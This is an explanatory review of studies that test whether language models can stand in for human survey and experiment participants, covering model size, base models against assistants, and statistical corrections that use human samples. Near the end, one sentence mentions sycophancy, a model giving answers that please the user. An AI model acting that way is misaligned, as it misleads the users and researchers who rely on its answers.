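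The fourth experiment had the opposite result. Simulated participants estimated quantities such as the number of bones in an adult's body. With the three most advanced models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer was exactly right and at least the middle half of the answers were identical. For example, most simulated participants correctly gave the melting point of aluminum as 660 degrees Celsius, which a typical person doesn't know. Aher and colleagues warned about this hyper-accuracy. The answers are as uniform as one person's, but more accurate than a typical person's.

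Aher and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the problem by making models more truthful, since the earlier models in the series didn't show it. That is plausible, but the models also differed in age and capability, so the comparison can't show whether post-training was the cause.

### What improves with size

*Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) gives the clearest comparison of sizes because it used Pythia, a family of base models that share one design and one body of training text. People had filled in missing words, and the researchers checked whether each model ranked those words in the same order of popularity. The match improved roughly with the logarithm of model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters, so each doubling brought a similar gain. The measure is lenient because it ignores any probability a model gives to words that nobody chose.

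Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, found a similar trend across a much wider range of tasks. They tested 45 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality questionnaires. The score for each question is

S = 100 × (1 − D / D₀)

where D is the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's, and D₀ is the average distance between people's answers and an even split across the dataset. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that always gives every option an equal share averages 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 scored below zero.

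Among the Qwen2.5 assistants, the score rose from −12.0 with 3 billion parameters to 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion. The gain per tenfold increase in size fell from about 35 points between the first two models to about 11 between the last two.

A model can get a positive score without resembling a population. Suppose a dataset has three yes/no questions on which people split 95/5, 80/20 and 60/40. The table compares a typical person, who always gives the majority's answer, with a respondent who answers yes half the time on every question.

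| People's answers | Score of the typical person | Score of the even split |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 82 | −59 |
| 80/20 | 29 | −6 |
| 60/40 | −41 | 65 |
| Average | 24 | 0 |

The typical person does well overall because the gains on questions where people agree outweigh the losses where they don't.

Hu and colleagues read the answer probabilities of base models but asked assistants to state percentages, because the assistants' probabilities matched people much less well. The assistants' gains with size therefore show greater knowledge of how people answer, but an assistant asked the same question repeatedly could still give nearly identical answers. Other results also suggest that knowledge matters most. Across eight models, the scores correlated at 0.94 with a broad test of knowledge and reasoning but at only 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. Extra reasoning before the answer made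 little difference, lowering Claude's score from 40.8 to 39.5 and raising that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0.

On questions about manipulativeness, belief in conspiracies and which jokes are funny, even the best models often did worse than a guess that divided people evenly among the answers. They predicted opinions better than choices between gambles. The average scores of the five leading models fell by 1 to 5 points when they were told to answer for a particular group instead of the whole population, but by about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop is probably smaller on typical questions.

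### Knowing the answer but not the mistakes

School tests can measure knowledge of the right answer separately from knowledge of the mistakes people make. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 assistants, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, on 549 multiple-choice questions from American school tests and 504 from reading tests for learners of English. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each of the four options, averaged over four orderings of the options.

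The largest models put nearly all their probability on one option. Säuberli and colleagues corrected for this by choosing the temperature that best fitted the human data for each model and each set of questions. They used the same data for fitting and testing, so the results are a best case. After this correction, larger models came closer to the students' answers.

Despite that improvement, only a few very large models significantly beat a simple baseline that uses the correct answer but no other information about the question, and they did so only on one set of reading questions. If students get 60 percent of a test's questions right, the baseline might predict that, on every question, 60 percent of students choose the correct answer and about 13 percent choose each wrong one. Students are often drawn to one particular wrong answer, and the models couldn't predict which. Using a smaller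 model or adjusting the temperature didn't solve this.

Säuberli and colleagues also tested the group reading and a version of the single-person reading. For the group reading, they compared the model's probability of the correct answer with the share of students who got the question right. The correlation was between 0.32 and 0.56 on the easiest reading test for language learners, and mostly lower elsewhere. For the single-person reading, they treated the model as one student of average ability. In the standard model of test answers, the probability that a student answers correctly is

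P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, and c is the chance of a correct guess. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, an average student (θ = 0) has an 80 percent chance of answering an easy question (b = −1) correctly and a 45 percent chance of answering a hard one (b = 1) correctly.

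The models' probabilities also matched this average student poorly. On some fourth-grade history questions, several models were more confident on the questions students found harder. Size had no clear effect on either comparison. The models resembled one another far more than they resembled people, and models of similar size were especially alike. The same questions would therefore be easy for a panel of large models, whether or not they are easy for students.

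### Where smaller models score higher

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models could do worse than smaller ones. Its 30 tests come from 15 studies of what people think and do about online security and privacy. Twelve models answered as personas that matched the original participants in age, sex, education and income. Their average scores ranged only from 50 to 64 out of 100.

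| Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.0 | GPT-4.1 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.5 |

These pairs belong to the same generation, so age can't explain the difference. Newer models did slightly better. GPT-5 models averaged 59.9, and GPT-4.1 models averaged 57.0. More reasoning lowered GPT-5's score by one point. Li and colleagues suggest that hyper-accuracy may be responsible, because real people make such decisions quickly and with limited attention.

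The scoring makes this result hard to interpret. Eleven of the tests compare how often people do something under two conditions, such as revealing personal details on a casual-looking website and on a professional-looking one. If r is the first rate divided by the second and the effect goes in the right direction, the score is

S = 50 + 50 × ln r / ln 100

with r capped at 100. The formula doesn't include the size of the effect among real people. A simulation with rates of 70 and 50 percent scores 54, while one with rates of 70 and 7 percent scores 75, even if the first is closer to the human result. A simulation with no effect at all still scores 50. The benchmark can thus reward a model for exaggerating. Li and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3 and ran no significance tests on the scores, so small gaps between models mean little, though a gap of more than ten points is harder to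 dismiss.

### From a varied group to one typical person

Rodriguez and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether larger models behave more like one typical person. They used a word association task, in which people say the first word that comes to mind after a cue such as "beach". About 100 people had responded to each of 490 cues, and the researchers ran three assistants 100 times per cue at four temperatures.

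They counted the different responses to each cue and measured how typical the responses were. To measure typicality, they calculated how popular each response was among people, in standard deviations above the average response to that cue, then averaged over all the runs.

| Respondents | Parameters | Different responses, temperature 1 | Typicality, temperature 1 | Different responses, temperature 2 | Typicality, temperature 2 |
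|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 38.4 | 1.67 | | |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 14.5 | 1.50 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 6.8 | 1.81 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 1.4 | 2.56 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

At a temperature of 1, Qwen usually gave the same response in all 100 runs, and that response tended to be one that many people gave. For "beach", 47 percent of people answered "sand", and Qwen gave that response in every run. Mistral gave it in 49 percent of runs and gave 16 different responses in the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that Qwen resembles a single prototypical person, while the two smaller models are more like a group of individuals with their own peculiarities.

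The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is good. Qwen's responses were very uniform and more typical than an average human response, as the single-person reading predicts. For some cues, though, it gave responses that few or no people gave.

The evidence that Mistral simulates a group of individuals is weaker, because all 100 runs used the same prompt and no simulated person answered twice. Its variety could come from one undecided respondent. When Rodriguez and colleagues raised the temperature to 2, Mistral produced 9,749 different responses over all the cues, more than the 9,175 from people, but many were words that hardly anyone says. Murthy and colleagues used similarly small models and found that the simulated people disagreed but didn't fall into groups with different concepts.

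The study also can't show that size caused the difference, because the three models have different developers and training, and only one is large. Results from other tasks don't consistently track model size either. In the repeated answers that Wu and colleagues collected, Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, varied far less than GPT-5.2, which is presumably much larger.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree" for 96 categories, repeating each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers about trees. When the prompt was to pick a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity". In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

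Models from major developers showed more of this convergence than small, community-made or search-based models, so small models do not explain it. In an average category, the most common answer made up 64 percent of answers among the 87 models in the first group and 56 percent among the 18 in the second. Excluding the major developers' small models barely changed the first figure. But Parikh cites a benchmark that found larger models often less varied than smaller ones from the same family, so size may still matter within a family.

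The models whose answers differed most from the others' had received little post-training or had been trained to play particular characters. Most of their originality came from random sampling. When Parikh made them always choose the most probable word, their answers moved back toward those of the other models.

### Base models compared with their own assistants

Comparing an assistant with its base model holds size and generation constant. Binz and colleagues did this with Psych-201, which contains 25,906,599 responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions.

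The score is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. Base models are trained to minimize this same penalty. The best model, the 72-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21 percent. That is better than it may sound, because some responses are whole words rather than choices between two keys.

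Binz and colleagues found that assistants did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The gap, measured as Cohen's d and averaged across experiments, was 0.11 for ordinary assistants, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models also trained to process images. The gap appeared in every kind of experiment but was largest in those on language and reasoning.

These effects are consistent but small. If both sets of penalties were normally distributed, a d of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen penalty for the reasoning model was larger than one for the base model about 54 percent of the time.

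Binz and colleagues also checked whether assistants score worse only because their answers vary too little. The sharpening formula predicts such a loss: if people split 60/40 and post-training turns a model's 60/40 into 94/6, the average penalty rises from 0.67 to 1.16. But the model's most likely answer stays the same, so it still matches 60 percent of individual choices. In the experiments with a fixed set of options, the assistants' accuracy fell too, so their most likely answers had moved away from what people do. This is evidence against the idea that post-training merely turns a varied group into its most typical member.

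Further training can also make a model more like people. Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology transcripts, predicted people's responses better than its base model in experiments it hadn't trained on (average d = 0.28, standard error = 0.10). The harm therefore seems to come from what developers reward, not from additional training itself.

### When assistants predict people better

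Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with the assistants trained from them on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds. In a bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to divide some money. The models read the game up to a person's decision, and the researchers correlated the probability each model gave to an answer, such as "accept", with what the person did. The correlation was stronger for the base model in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. When both models received identically formatted prompts, the base model still did better about five times as often as the assistant.

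The advantage depended on whether there was any history to read.

| Decisions | Comparisons the base model won | Comparisons the assistant won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiating a price, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
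| Games with only one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how people should act from how they do act. In the one-round games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The assistants' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 and the base models' at 0.28. Over several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and return favors, and people who rate chatbot answers are less likely to reward such behavior.

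The mixture theory suggests another reason, compatible with theirs. A base model can use the earlier rounds to infer what kind of player it is dealing with. If an assistant's personality hardly depends on the context, as Kang and colleagues argue, the assistant benefits less from those rounds. No one has tested this explanation directly. In addition, the human players were facing language models, usually without knowing it, and might have behaved differently against people.

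On SimBench, which contains no such histories, assistants with more than about 10 billion parameters usually scored higher than their base models. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their assistants and grouped the questions by entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and, on their scale, 1 when every option is equally popular. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions with nearly unanimous answers. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94 across the groups of questions, and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a 76 to 24 split on a yes/no question.

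A typical person who always gives the majority's answer would produce this pattern, as the three-question example shows. Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training lowered the score by 1.7 points by making answers less varied, but raised it by 6.5 points in other ways, probably because assistants follow instructions better.

Centaur also beat its base model in SimBench, with a score of 8.5, but the ordinary assistant from the same base model scored 16.6. Centaur's gains came on questions that divide people, while the assistant's came on questions where people agree. To get both strengths, Kang and colleagues built a "tandem model", in which a base model writes several possible replies and an assistant picks one without rewriting it. In their tests on human conversations, this gave the best overall combination of accuracy and variety.

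### Which stage narrows the answers

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, before any training with rewards. Parikh used open models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Supervised fine-tuning moved the models' one-word answers furthest toward the answers most models give, and the later stages changed them little.

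The sharpening formula describes training with rewards, so it can't explain most of that shift. Example answers come from a much narrower range of authors than the rest of the training text, and learning to imitate them would also narrow a model's answers. Parikh cites another study that found the largest loss of variety during training on people's preferences. The two studies used different measures, and results from one-word answers may not apply to opinions or longer texts.

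### Newer generations

Binz and colleagues found that newer base models in the Qwen family predict people better than older ones, and that the gap between base models and assistants has widened.

| Generation | Gap between base model and assistant (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

A wider gap means that post-training now removes more of what the base model had learned about people. Newer assistants don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones, because the base models also improved. The table covers only one model family, so other developers' models may not show the same trend.

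Parikh's results suggest that newer models don't all give more common answers than older ones. He scored each model, in bits, by how common its answers were among the other models' answers. Each additional bit means that the answers were half as common. OpenAI's models went from 2.06 bits with GPT-3.5 to 1.24 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which means that the share of other models' answers that matched a typical answer rose from about 24 to 42 percent. Anthropic's went from 2.29 bits with Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 with Claude Opus 4.5, then back up to 1.98 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Parikh found no general trend over time after accounting for whether each model was a developer's small or large version.

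These scores measure agreement with other models, whose most common answer sometimes differs from the most common answer among people. But the reversal at Anthropic shows that newer assistants don't always become more uniform.

### Why the results disagree

Findings about model size conflict partly because the questions differ. Larger models know more, which helps when people mostly agree or mostly know the answer, but hurts when a realistic simulation has to include mistakes. This explains how larger models could score higher on SimBench and still produce simulated participants who all know the melting point of aluminum.

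How models rank also depends on the score used. In the word association study, Qwen ranked first for typicality and last for variety. Rankings probably also depend on how researchers collect the answers. GPT-4.1 was among the best models in SimBench, where it stated percentages, but came last in the security and privacy benchmark, where it answered as one persona at a time. The two benchmarks also cover different subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

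For base models and assistants, the results depend largely on what the model could read before it answered.

| Study | What the model read first | Usually closer to people |
|---|---|---|
| Binz and colleagues | The person's session so far | Base models |
| Shapira and colleagues, later rounds | The game so far | Base models |
| Shapira and colleagues, single decisions | Only the problem | Assistants |
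| Hu and colleagues | The question and a description of the group | Assistants, among larger models |
| Säuberli and colleagues | Only the question | Assistants, by a small margin |

Some results don't fit this pattern. Shapira and colleagues cite Suh and others (2025), who found that assistants predicted the distribution of opinions far less well than base models, even though there was no history to read. This may be compatible with SimBench's results, because many opinion questions divide people and SimBench also found assistants worse on the most divided questions.

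The two studies found opposite effects of model size on the gap between base models and assistants. In bargaining, the base models' advantage in correlation grew from 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. In SimBench, larger size favored the assistants. The histories and the different ways of collecting answers could both contribute to this difference, but neither study varied them separately.

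These studies also don't test base models and assistants across many sizes of one model family while collecting at least two answers from each simulated person. That comparison would be the most relevant to whether a model represents one typical person or a group of individuals. Without it, a small model's more varied answers could mean that it simulates more kinds of people, or only that it answers less consistently when simulating the same person.

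## What this means for surveys and experiments

Simulated answers can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. A company choosing between two package designs needs to know which one people prefer on average, so a model that always gives the typical answer could be enough. A researcher studying political division needs answers that differ the way real people's do, which that model can't provide.

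### More runs do not correct a wrong average

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question 1,000 times, and the answers, on a five-point scale, have a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The usual 95 percent confidence interval is 3.8 ± 1.96 × 0.3/√1,000, or about 0.02 on either side. If the average among people is 3.4, the whole interval is far too high. With 100,000 runs, it would shrink to about 0.002 on either side but still be centered on 3.8.

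A confidence interval calculated from repeated runs of a model describes how far the result might be from the average of infinitely many runs, not how far the model is from people. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of nine randomly chosen people is typically off by 1.2/√9, or 0.4. If the model's average is also off by 0.4, nine people are about as accurate as any number of runs.

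Repeating a simulated survey has the same limitation. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, summarizes Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr's study of attitudes to plant-based meat alternatives. They ran the same 123-variable survey in three weekly waves, with a new human sample each week and 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

The three methods of simulating respondents differed in how consistent their results were between waves. The average pass rate for consistency was 0.59 when the model wrote a batch of respondents from a single prompt, and 0.75 when it built them one after another. The best method, which first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the human samples. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions.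 A market researcher who repeated the best simulation would have found it about as consistent as a human survey, but would not have learned whether its answers matched people's.

### Planning a sample size

Researchers often use a pilot study to decide how many participants they need. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people in each group should be about

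n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation within the groups. For a difference of 0.3 points, a simulated pilot with a standard deviation of 0.3 suggests about 16 people per group. If the true standard deviation is 1.2, the study needs about 251. With only 16 per group, it would have roughly a one in ten chance of detecting the difference.

The required sample size depends on the square of the standard deviation, σ, so even a moderate lack of variety matters. In Twin-2K-500, the digital twins' typical standard deviation was 57 percent of the human figure. A researcher who used them to estimate σ would recruit only about a third of the people needed. Base models' answers may vary more realistically than assistants' answers, but a researcher would still have to check their spread against human data.

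An earlier survey with a similar question is a safer source for the standard deviation. A small human pilot also works, since 30 people are usually enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 25 percent. The researcher can set δ to the smallest difference that would matter in practice instead of asking a model to predict the difference.

### Predicting the results of experiments

An experiment usually compares the average answers of groups that received different treatments, so a model whose answers vary too little could still predict the result. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, tested this on 156 published experiments from psychology and management, using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.

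The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, where an effect counted as reproduced if the simulated effect was statistically significant and in the same direction. They reproduced 46 to 63 percent of interactions, where the size of one effect depends on another factor. The models did worse on socially sensitive topics. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a drop from 77 to 42 percent for main effects in studies involving topics such as race and gender.

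The models were much less reliable when the original experiment had found no significant effect, and 68 to 83 percent of the simulated results in those cases were significant. Cui and colleagues suggest that this could reflect less noisy data, but they also warn that models may overestimate effects. Significant results are likely when the simulated answers vary so little. With 1,000 runs per condition and a standard deviation of 0.3, a difference of 0.03 points on a rating scale is significant. A small change in wording could easily produce that difference, even if the treatment has no effect on people.

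These rates make statistical significance in simulated results a poor way to choose which experiments to run on people. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, and 10 of them would work. If the simulations show a significant effect for 77 percent of the ideas that work and 75 percent of those that don't, the researcher would select about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 68 of the 90 others. About one in ten of the selected ideas would be good, roughly what choosing at random would give. This calculation assumes that the published null results were correct, but some of those experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect.

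Published positive results are an imperfect standard too. Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope* describes a project in which 292 researchers retested findings from 164 published studies and replicated about half of them, often with weaker effects. The studies differed from Cui and colleagues', so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But a model that reproduces most published effects may partly be reproducing what researchers reported, including some effects that a new group of people would not show.

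Effect sizes from models are also misleading. Cui and colleagues found that Fisher's z, a measure of effect size that nearly equals the correlation when effects are small, was two to three times higher for models than for people. A study of a true correlation of 0.1 needs about 783 participants for 80 percent power. A researcher who assumed a z twice as high would plan for only 198 participants, or 90 if the assumed z were three times as high.

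The order of the simulated effects is more useful. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Hewitt and others (2024) of 70 survey experiments, in which simulated effects correlated with the real ones at roughly 0.85. For Cui and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was roughly 0.5. If effects are normally distributed, the best of ten treatments is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean of the ten. The treatment a model ranks first would on average be 1.3 standard deviations better than the mean if the model's predictions correlate with the real effects at 0.85, and 0.8 better if they correlate at 0.5. Even the weaker model would help considerably in deciding what to test first.

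But those correlations compare effects across different experiments. The effects of ten versions of one advertisement probably differ much less, which makes them harder to rank. In a study by Manning and others (2024) that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

### Choosing between products

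Maier and colleagues' surveys on personal-care products are a favorable case for simulation because the main task was to rank products. Their method, semantic similarity rating, converts written reactions into ratings. Suppose a simulated shopper writes "I might buy it if it were on sale". The method might convert this into a 10 percent chance of a 2 on the purchase scale, a 50 percent chance of a 3 and a 40 percent chance of a 4, which averages 3.3. A model asked for a number directly might answer 3 for this product and most others, which would leave most of them tied. Ratings converted from written reactions can still differ enough to rank the products.

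Maier and colleagues worked at the consulting company PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive, so they have a commercial interest in the method. Their results are still strong evidence for rankings within this kind of product, but that evidence doesn't extend to different kinds of customers. The method did not consistently reproduce patterns by gender, region or ethnicity. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) reports that Maier and colleagues advise against interpreting such subgroup results. Subgroups were also a problem for the Pew Research Center's simulated respondents.

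A correct ranking also doesn't give a company the right price. Tigre and Souto cite a study by Brand and others (2025) in which GPT-3.5 estimated that people would pay about three times as much for a projector built into a laptop as they actually would. GPT-4o's estimates were close to the human ones.

To find market segments (groups of customers with similar preferences), companies need data on how individuals differ as well as averages. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a set of guidelines for marketing researchers, points out that researchers can add variety through the prompt, but only the kinds they choose. Segments that nobody expected would still be missing from the model's answers.

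### Why one successful check is not enough

Researchers often compare a model's answers with people's on some questions and then use the model alone on others. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate". They argue that it can be useful for exploration but doesn't justify conclusions about people, even if the model's errors in the comparison were small.

One reason is that small errors can be related to the factor under study. Suppose a model's predictions of charitable donations are $1 too high for Democrats and $1 too low for Republicans. If the groups are the same size, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the parties is off by $2. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and others (2024) in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate. A regression using those labels had a bias of roughly 30 percent, and its 95 percent confidence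 intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

The published experiments used to check the model may also be in its training data. Hullman and colleagues note that only one of the 53 studies in a review by Anthis and colleagues compared predictions on new scenarios.

A method by Manning and Horton (2025) avoids this problem for a limited set of scenarios. The researcher first lists every version of a scenario they want to study, such as every combination of the number of players and the amount of money in a game. People then play a random selection of these versions. The model's accuracy on that selection is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model memorized some of them. The estimate doesn't apply to games outside the list.

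*Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (Ludwig et al., 2024) concludes that researchers should collect at least some human answers and use simulated participants to amplify rather than replace them.

### Correcting a model with human answers

Statistical calibration does this by combining a small human sample with many predictions. For each of n people, the researcher has the person's real answer Y and the model's prediction f. The model also makes predictions for N other people from the same population, whose answers are unknown. The corrected average is

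estimate = mean of f over the N cases + mean of (Y − f) over the n human cases

Suppose the predictions average 3.8 in both groups and the human answers average 3.4. The correction is −0.4, and the estimate is 3.4. The model's error doesn't matter as long as its average is the same in both groups. The human sample must therefore be representative of the population, and the researcher must not train the model on that sample's answers.

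The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Since predictions are easy to generate, N can be very large, which makes the first part close to 0. The second part depends on how well the model predicts differences between people. If the model predicts the same answer for everyone, f is a constant, so Var(f) is 0 and Var(Y − f) equals Var(Y). The total is then Var(Y)/n, the same as the variance of the human average without a model. This holds even if the model's answer is the true average, because the researcher can only learn that from the human answers.

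A model that predicts people badly can make the estimate worse. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the predictions have one of 1.0, and the two correlate at 0.2, then Var(Y − f) is 1.44 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 × 1.2 × 1 = 1.96, compared with 1.44 for the human answers alone. A version called prediction-powered inference avoids this by giving the predictions a weight λ:

estimate = mean of Y − λ × (mean of f over the human cases − mean of f over the N cases)

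Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 gives the human average. The best λ gives bad predictions little weight. With this λ and very many predictions, an estimate from n people is as precise as an average of n/(1 − ρ²) people's answers alone, where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the real answers. The table applies this formula to results from earlier studies. Its figures are approximate because ρ differs between questions.

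| Predictions | ρ | 100 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer for everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Peng and colleagues' digital twins | 0.20 | 104 |
| The true average for each profile in Suchecki and Florès' European data | 0.44 | 124 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins, with reasoning | 0.59 | 153 |
| Each person's stable opinion, if 61 percent of the variance is stable | 0.78 | 256 |

The third row describes a model that perfectly simulates one typical person per group. It would make 100 people as useful as 124, but an ordinary regression on the same facts could achieve much of this gain. The last row is close to the best any method could do, because people don't always answer consistently.

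Actual gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and others (2025) that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predictions. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13 percent. Krsteski and others (2025) gained up to 14 percent in two social surveys with 100 human answers. Gains of this size could save the cost of a thousand participants in a large study, but only about 14 in a small one.

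A model that ignores differences between individuals can help more when a study averages over many scenarios. If people agree that one dilemma is easy and another is hard, predictions that vary only with the dilemma will still correlate with their decisions. In an experiment that compares two fixed conditions, such a model makes the same prediction for everyone in a condition, so it adds no precision, however well it predicts the effect.

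Correcting the overall average can also make results for subgroups worse. Suppose a model's answers are 0.8 points too high for young people and right for old people, and the groups are equally large. Subtracting the average error of 0.4 corrects the overall average, but the answers for young people are still 0.4 too high and those for old people are now 0.4 too low. Tigre and Souto report that in one of Krsteski and others' tests, correcting for the whole population increased the bias for women by 58.5 percent. A researcher who needs results for women has to correct the model with human women's answers, which requires enough women in the human sample.

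Hullman and colleagues add that the correction is itself an estimate and can be inaccurate in any single study. Researchers who have collected enough human answers to estimate it well may no longer need the model.

### Trusting, correcting or abandoning a simulated panel

Tigre and Souto, who work at the marketing analytics company Recast and at Dell, propose a procedure for companies that already have a simulated panel of customers. The procedure separates errors in the panel's mix of people from errors in the answers those simulated people give.

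Suppose half of a company's customers are young, and 60 percent of the young and 30 percent of the old would buy a product, so 45 percent of all customers would buy it. In a simulated panel, 80 percent of the members are young, and 70 percent of the young and 30 percent of the old say they would buy it, so the panel predicts 62 percent. Giving the two age groups equal weight lowers the prediction to 50 percent. The remaining 5 points come from wrong answers by simulated young people, which reweighting the age groups doesn't correct.

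The procedure starts with the cheapest checks. The company compares the personas with its customer records, and abandons the panel if it would have to base its results on a tiny share of the personas. It then runs the same personas on several models. It should also abandon the panel if any two models' rankings of customer groups have a correlation below 0.50.

Agreement between models is not enough reason to trust a simulated result. Tigre and Souto compared three older models' simulations of how warmly Democrats, independents and Republicans rate the Democratic Party. All three models put the groups in the right order. But real Democrats gave the party an average rating of 73 out of 100, while simulated Democrats averaged 90 with GPT-3.5, 84 with GPT-4 and 55 with Falcon-40B.

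A panel that passes these checks still needs a comparison with real customers. For each customer group, the company calculates the slope

β = Cov(real answers, simulated answers) / Var(simulated answers)

A slope of 1 means that when one simulated answer is a point higher than another, the corresponding real answer is also a point higher on average. Tigre and Souto accept slopes between 0.5 and 1.5. In their worked example, the slope among older rural women is 0.48, so the company stops using the simulated answers for that group and relies on its human survey.

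The slope has weaknesses as a test. If every simulated answer is 0.4 points too high, the slope is still 1, so the company should also compare the averages. A panel that varies too little can also pass. The slope equals the correlation times the ratio of people's standard deviation to the panel's, so simulated answers that correlate with people's at only 0.3 and vary half as much have a slope of 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. If the model gives everyone in a group the same answer, the slope can't be calculated. Tigre and Souto describe their thresholds as working defaults and recommend checking whether nearby values would change the decision.

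The results for the digital twins in Twin-2K-500 show why a company has to repeat the comparison for each kind of question. The twins bought products in 43.1 percent of cases and the real people in 44.1 percent, and the rank correlation between their answers was 0.86. The correlation was only about 0.39 for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

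The correction step deals with customers who don't answer the company's survey. It requires a list of everyone the company invited, what it knows about each of them, and who responded. The estimate for M invited customers is

(1/M) Σ [μᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − μᵢ)]

Here μᵢ is customer i's expected answer, which a statistical model estimates from the customer's characteristics and the language model's prediction. Rᵢ is 1 if the customer responded and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the estimated probability of responding. Like calibration, the formula uses people's answers to correct the predictions. A respondent who had a 20 percent chance of answering counts five times, to make up for similar customers who didn't answer.

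To test the formula, Tigre and Souto hid some of the real answers in existing surveys and tried to recover the full average. When the chance of responding depended only on recorded facts, the average error on the 100-point party ratings was below 0.03 points. When it depended on the answer itself, the error was between 5 and 6 points, and the 95 percent intervals almost never contained the true value. If unhappy customers avoid a satisfaction survey for reasons the company's records don't reflect, neither the formula nor a language model can correct for their missing answers.

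In an earlier version of the procedure, the estimated difference between the model and people canceled out of the formula. Tigre and Souto acknowledge that that version's apparent success came mainly from the human average. Anyone who uses a corrected estimate should therefore compare it with the estimate from human answers alone.

### Whether to use simulated participants at all

Anthis and colleagues argue for cautious use. They think models are already suitable for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They also argue that most tests have used only a few of the available ways to improve simulations. One such way is to ask the model to predict answers as an expert instead of playing a persona, which may reduce sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that please the user.

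Training a model to be a fair assistant can make it a worse simulator of people. For example, a model that avoids stereotypes might make half of its simulated chief executives women, although about 90 percent of the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies were men in 2024.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, recommend that psychologists not use models as participants. They argue mainly that models, because they learn from text, can be expected to respond well to text that resembles their training data. But a new experiment may describe an unfamiliar situation in familiar words, and nothing guarantees that the model will respond to the meaning as people do.

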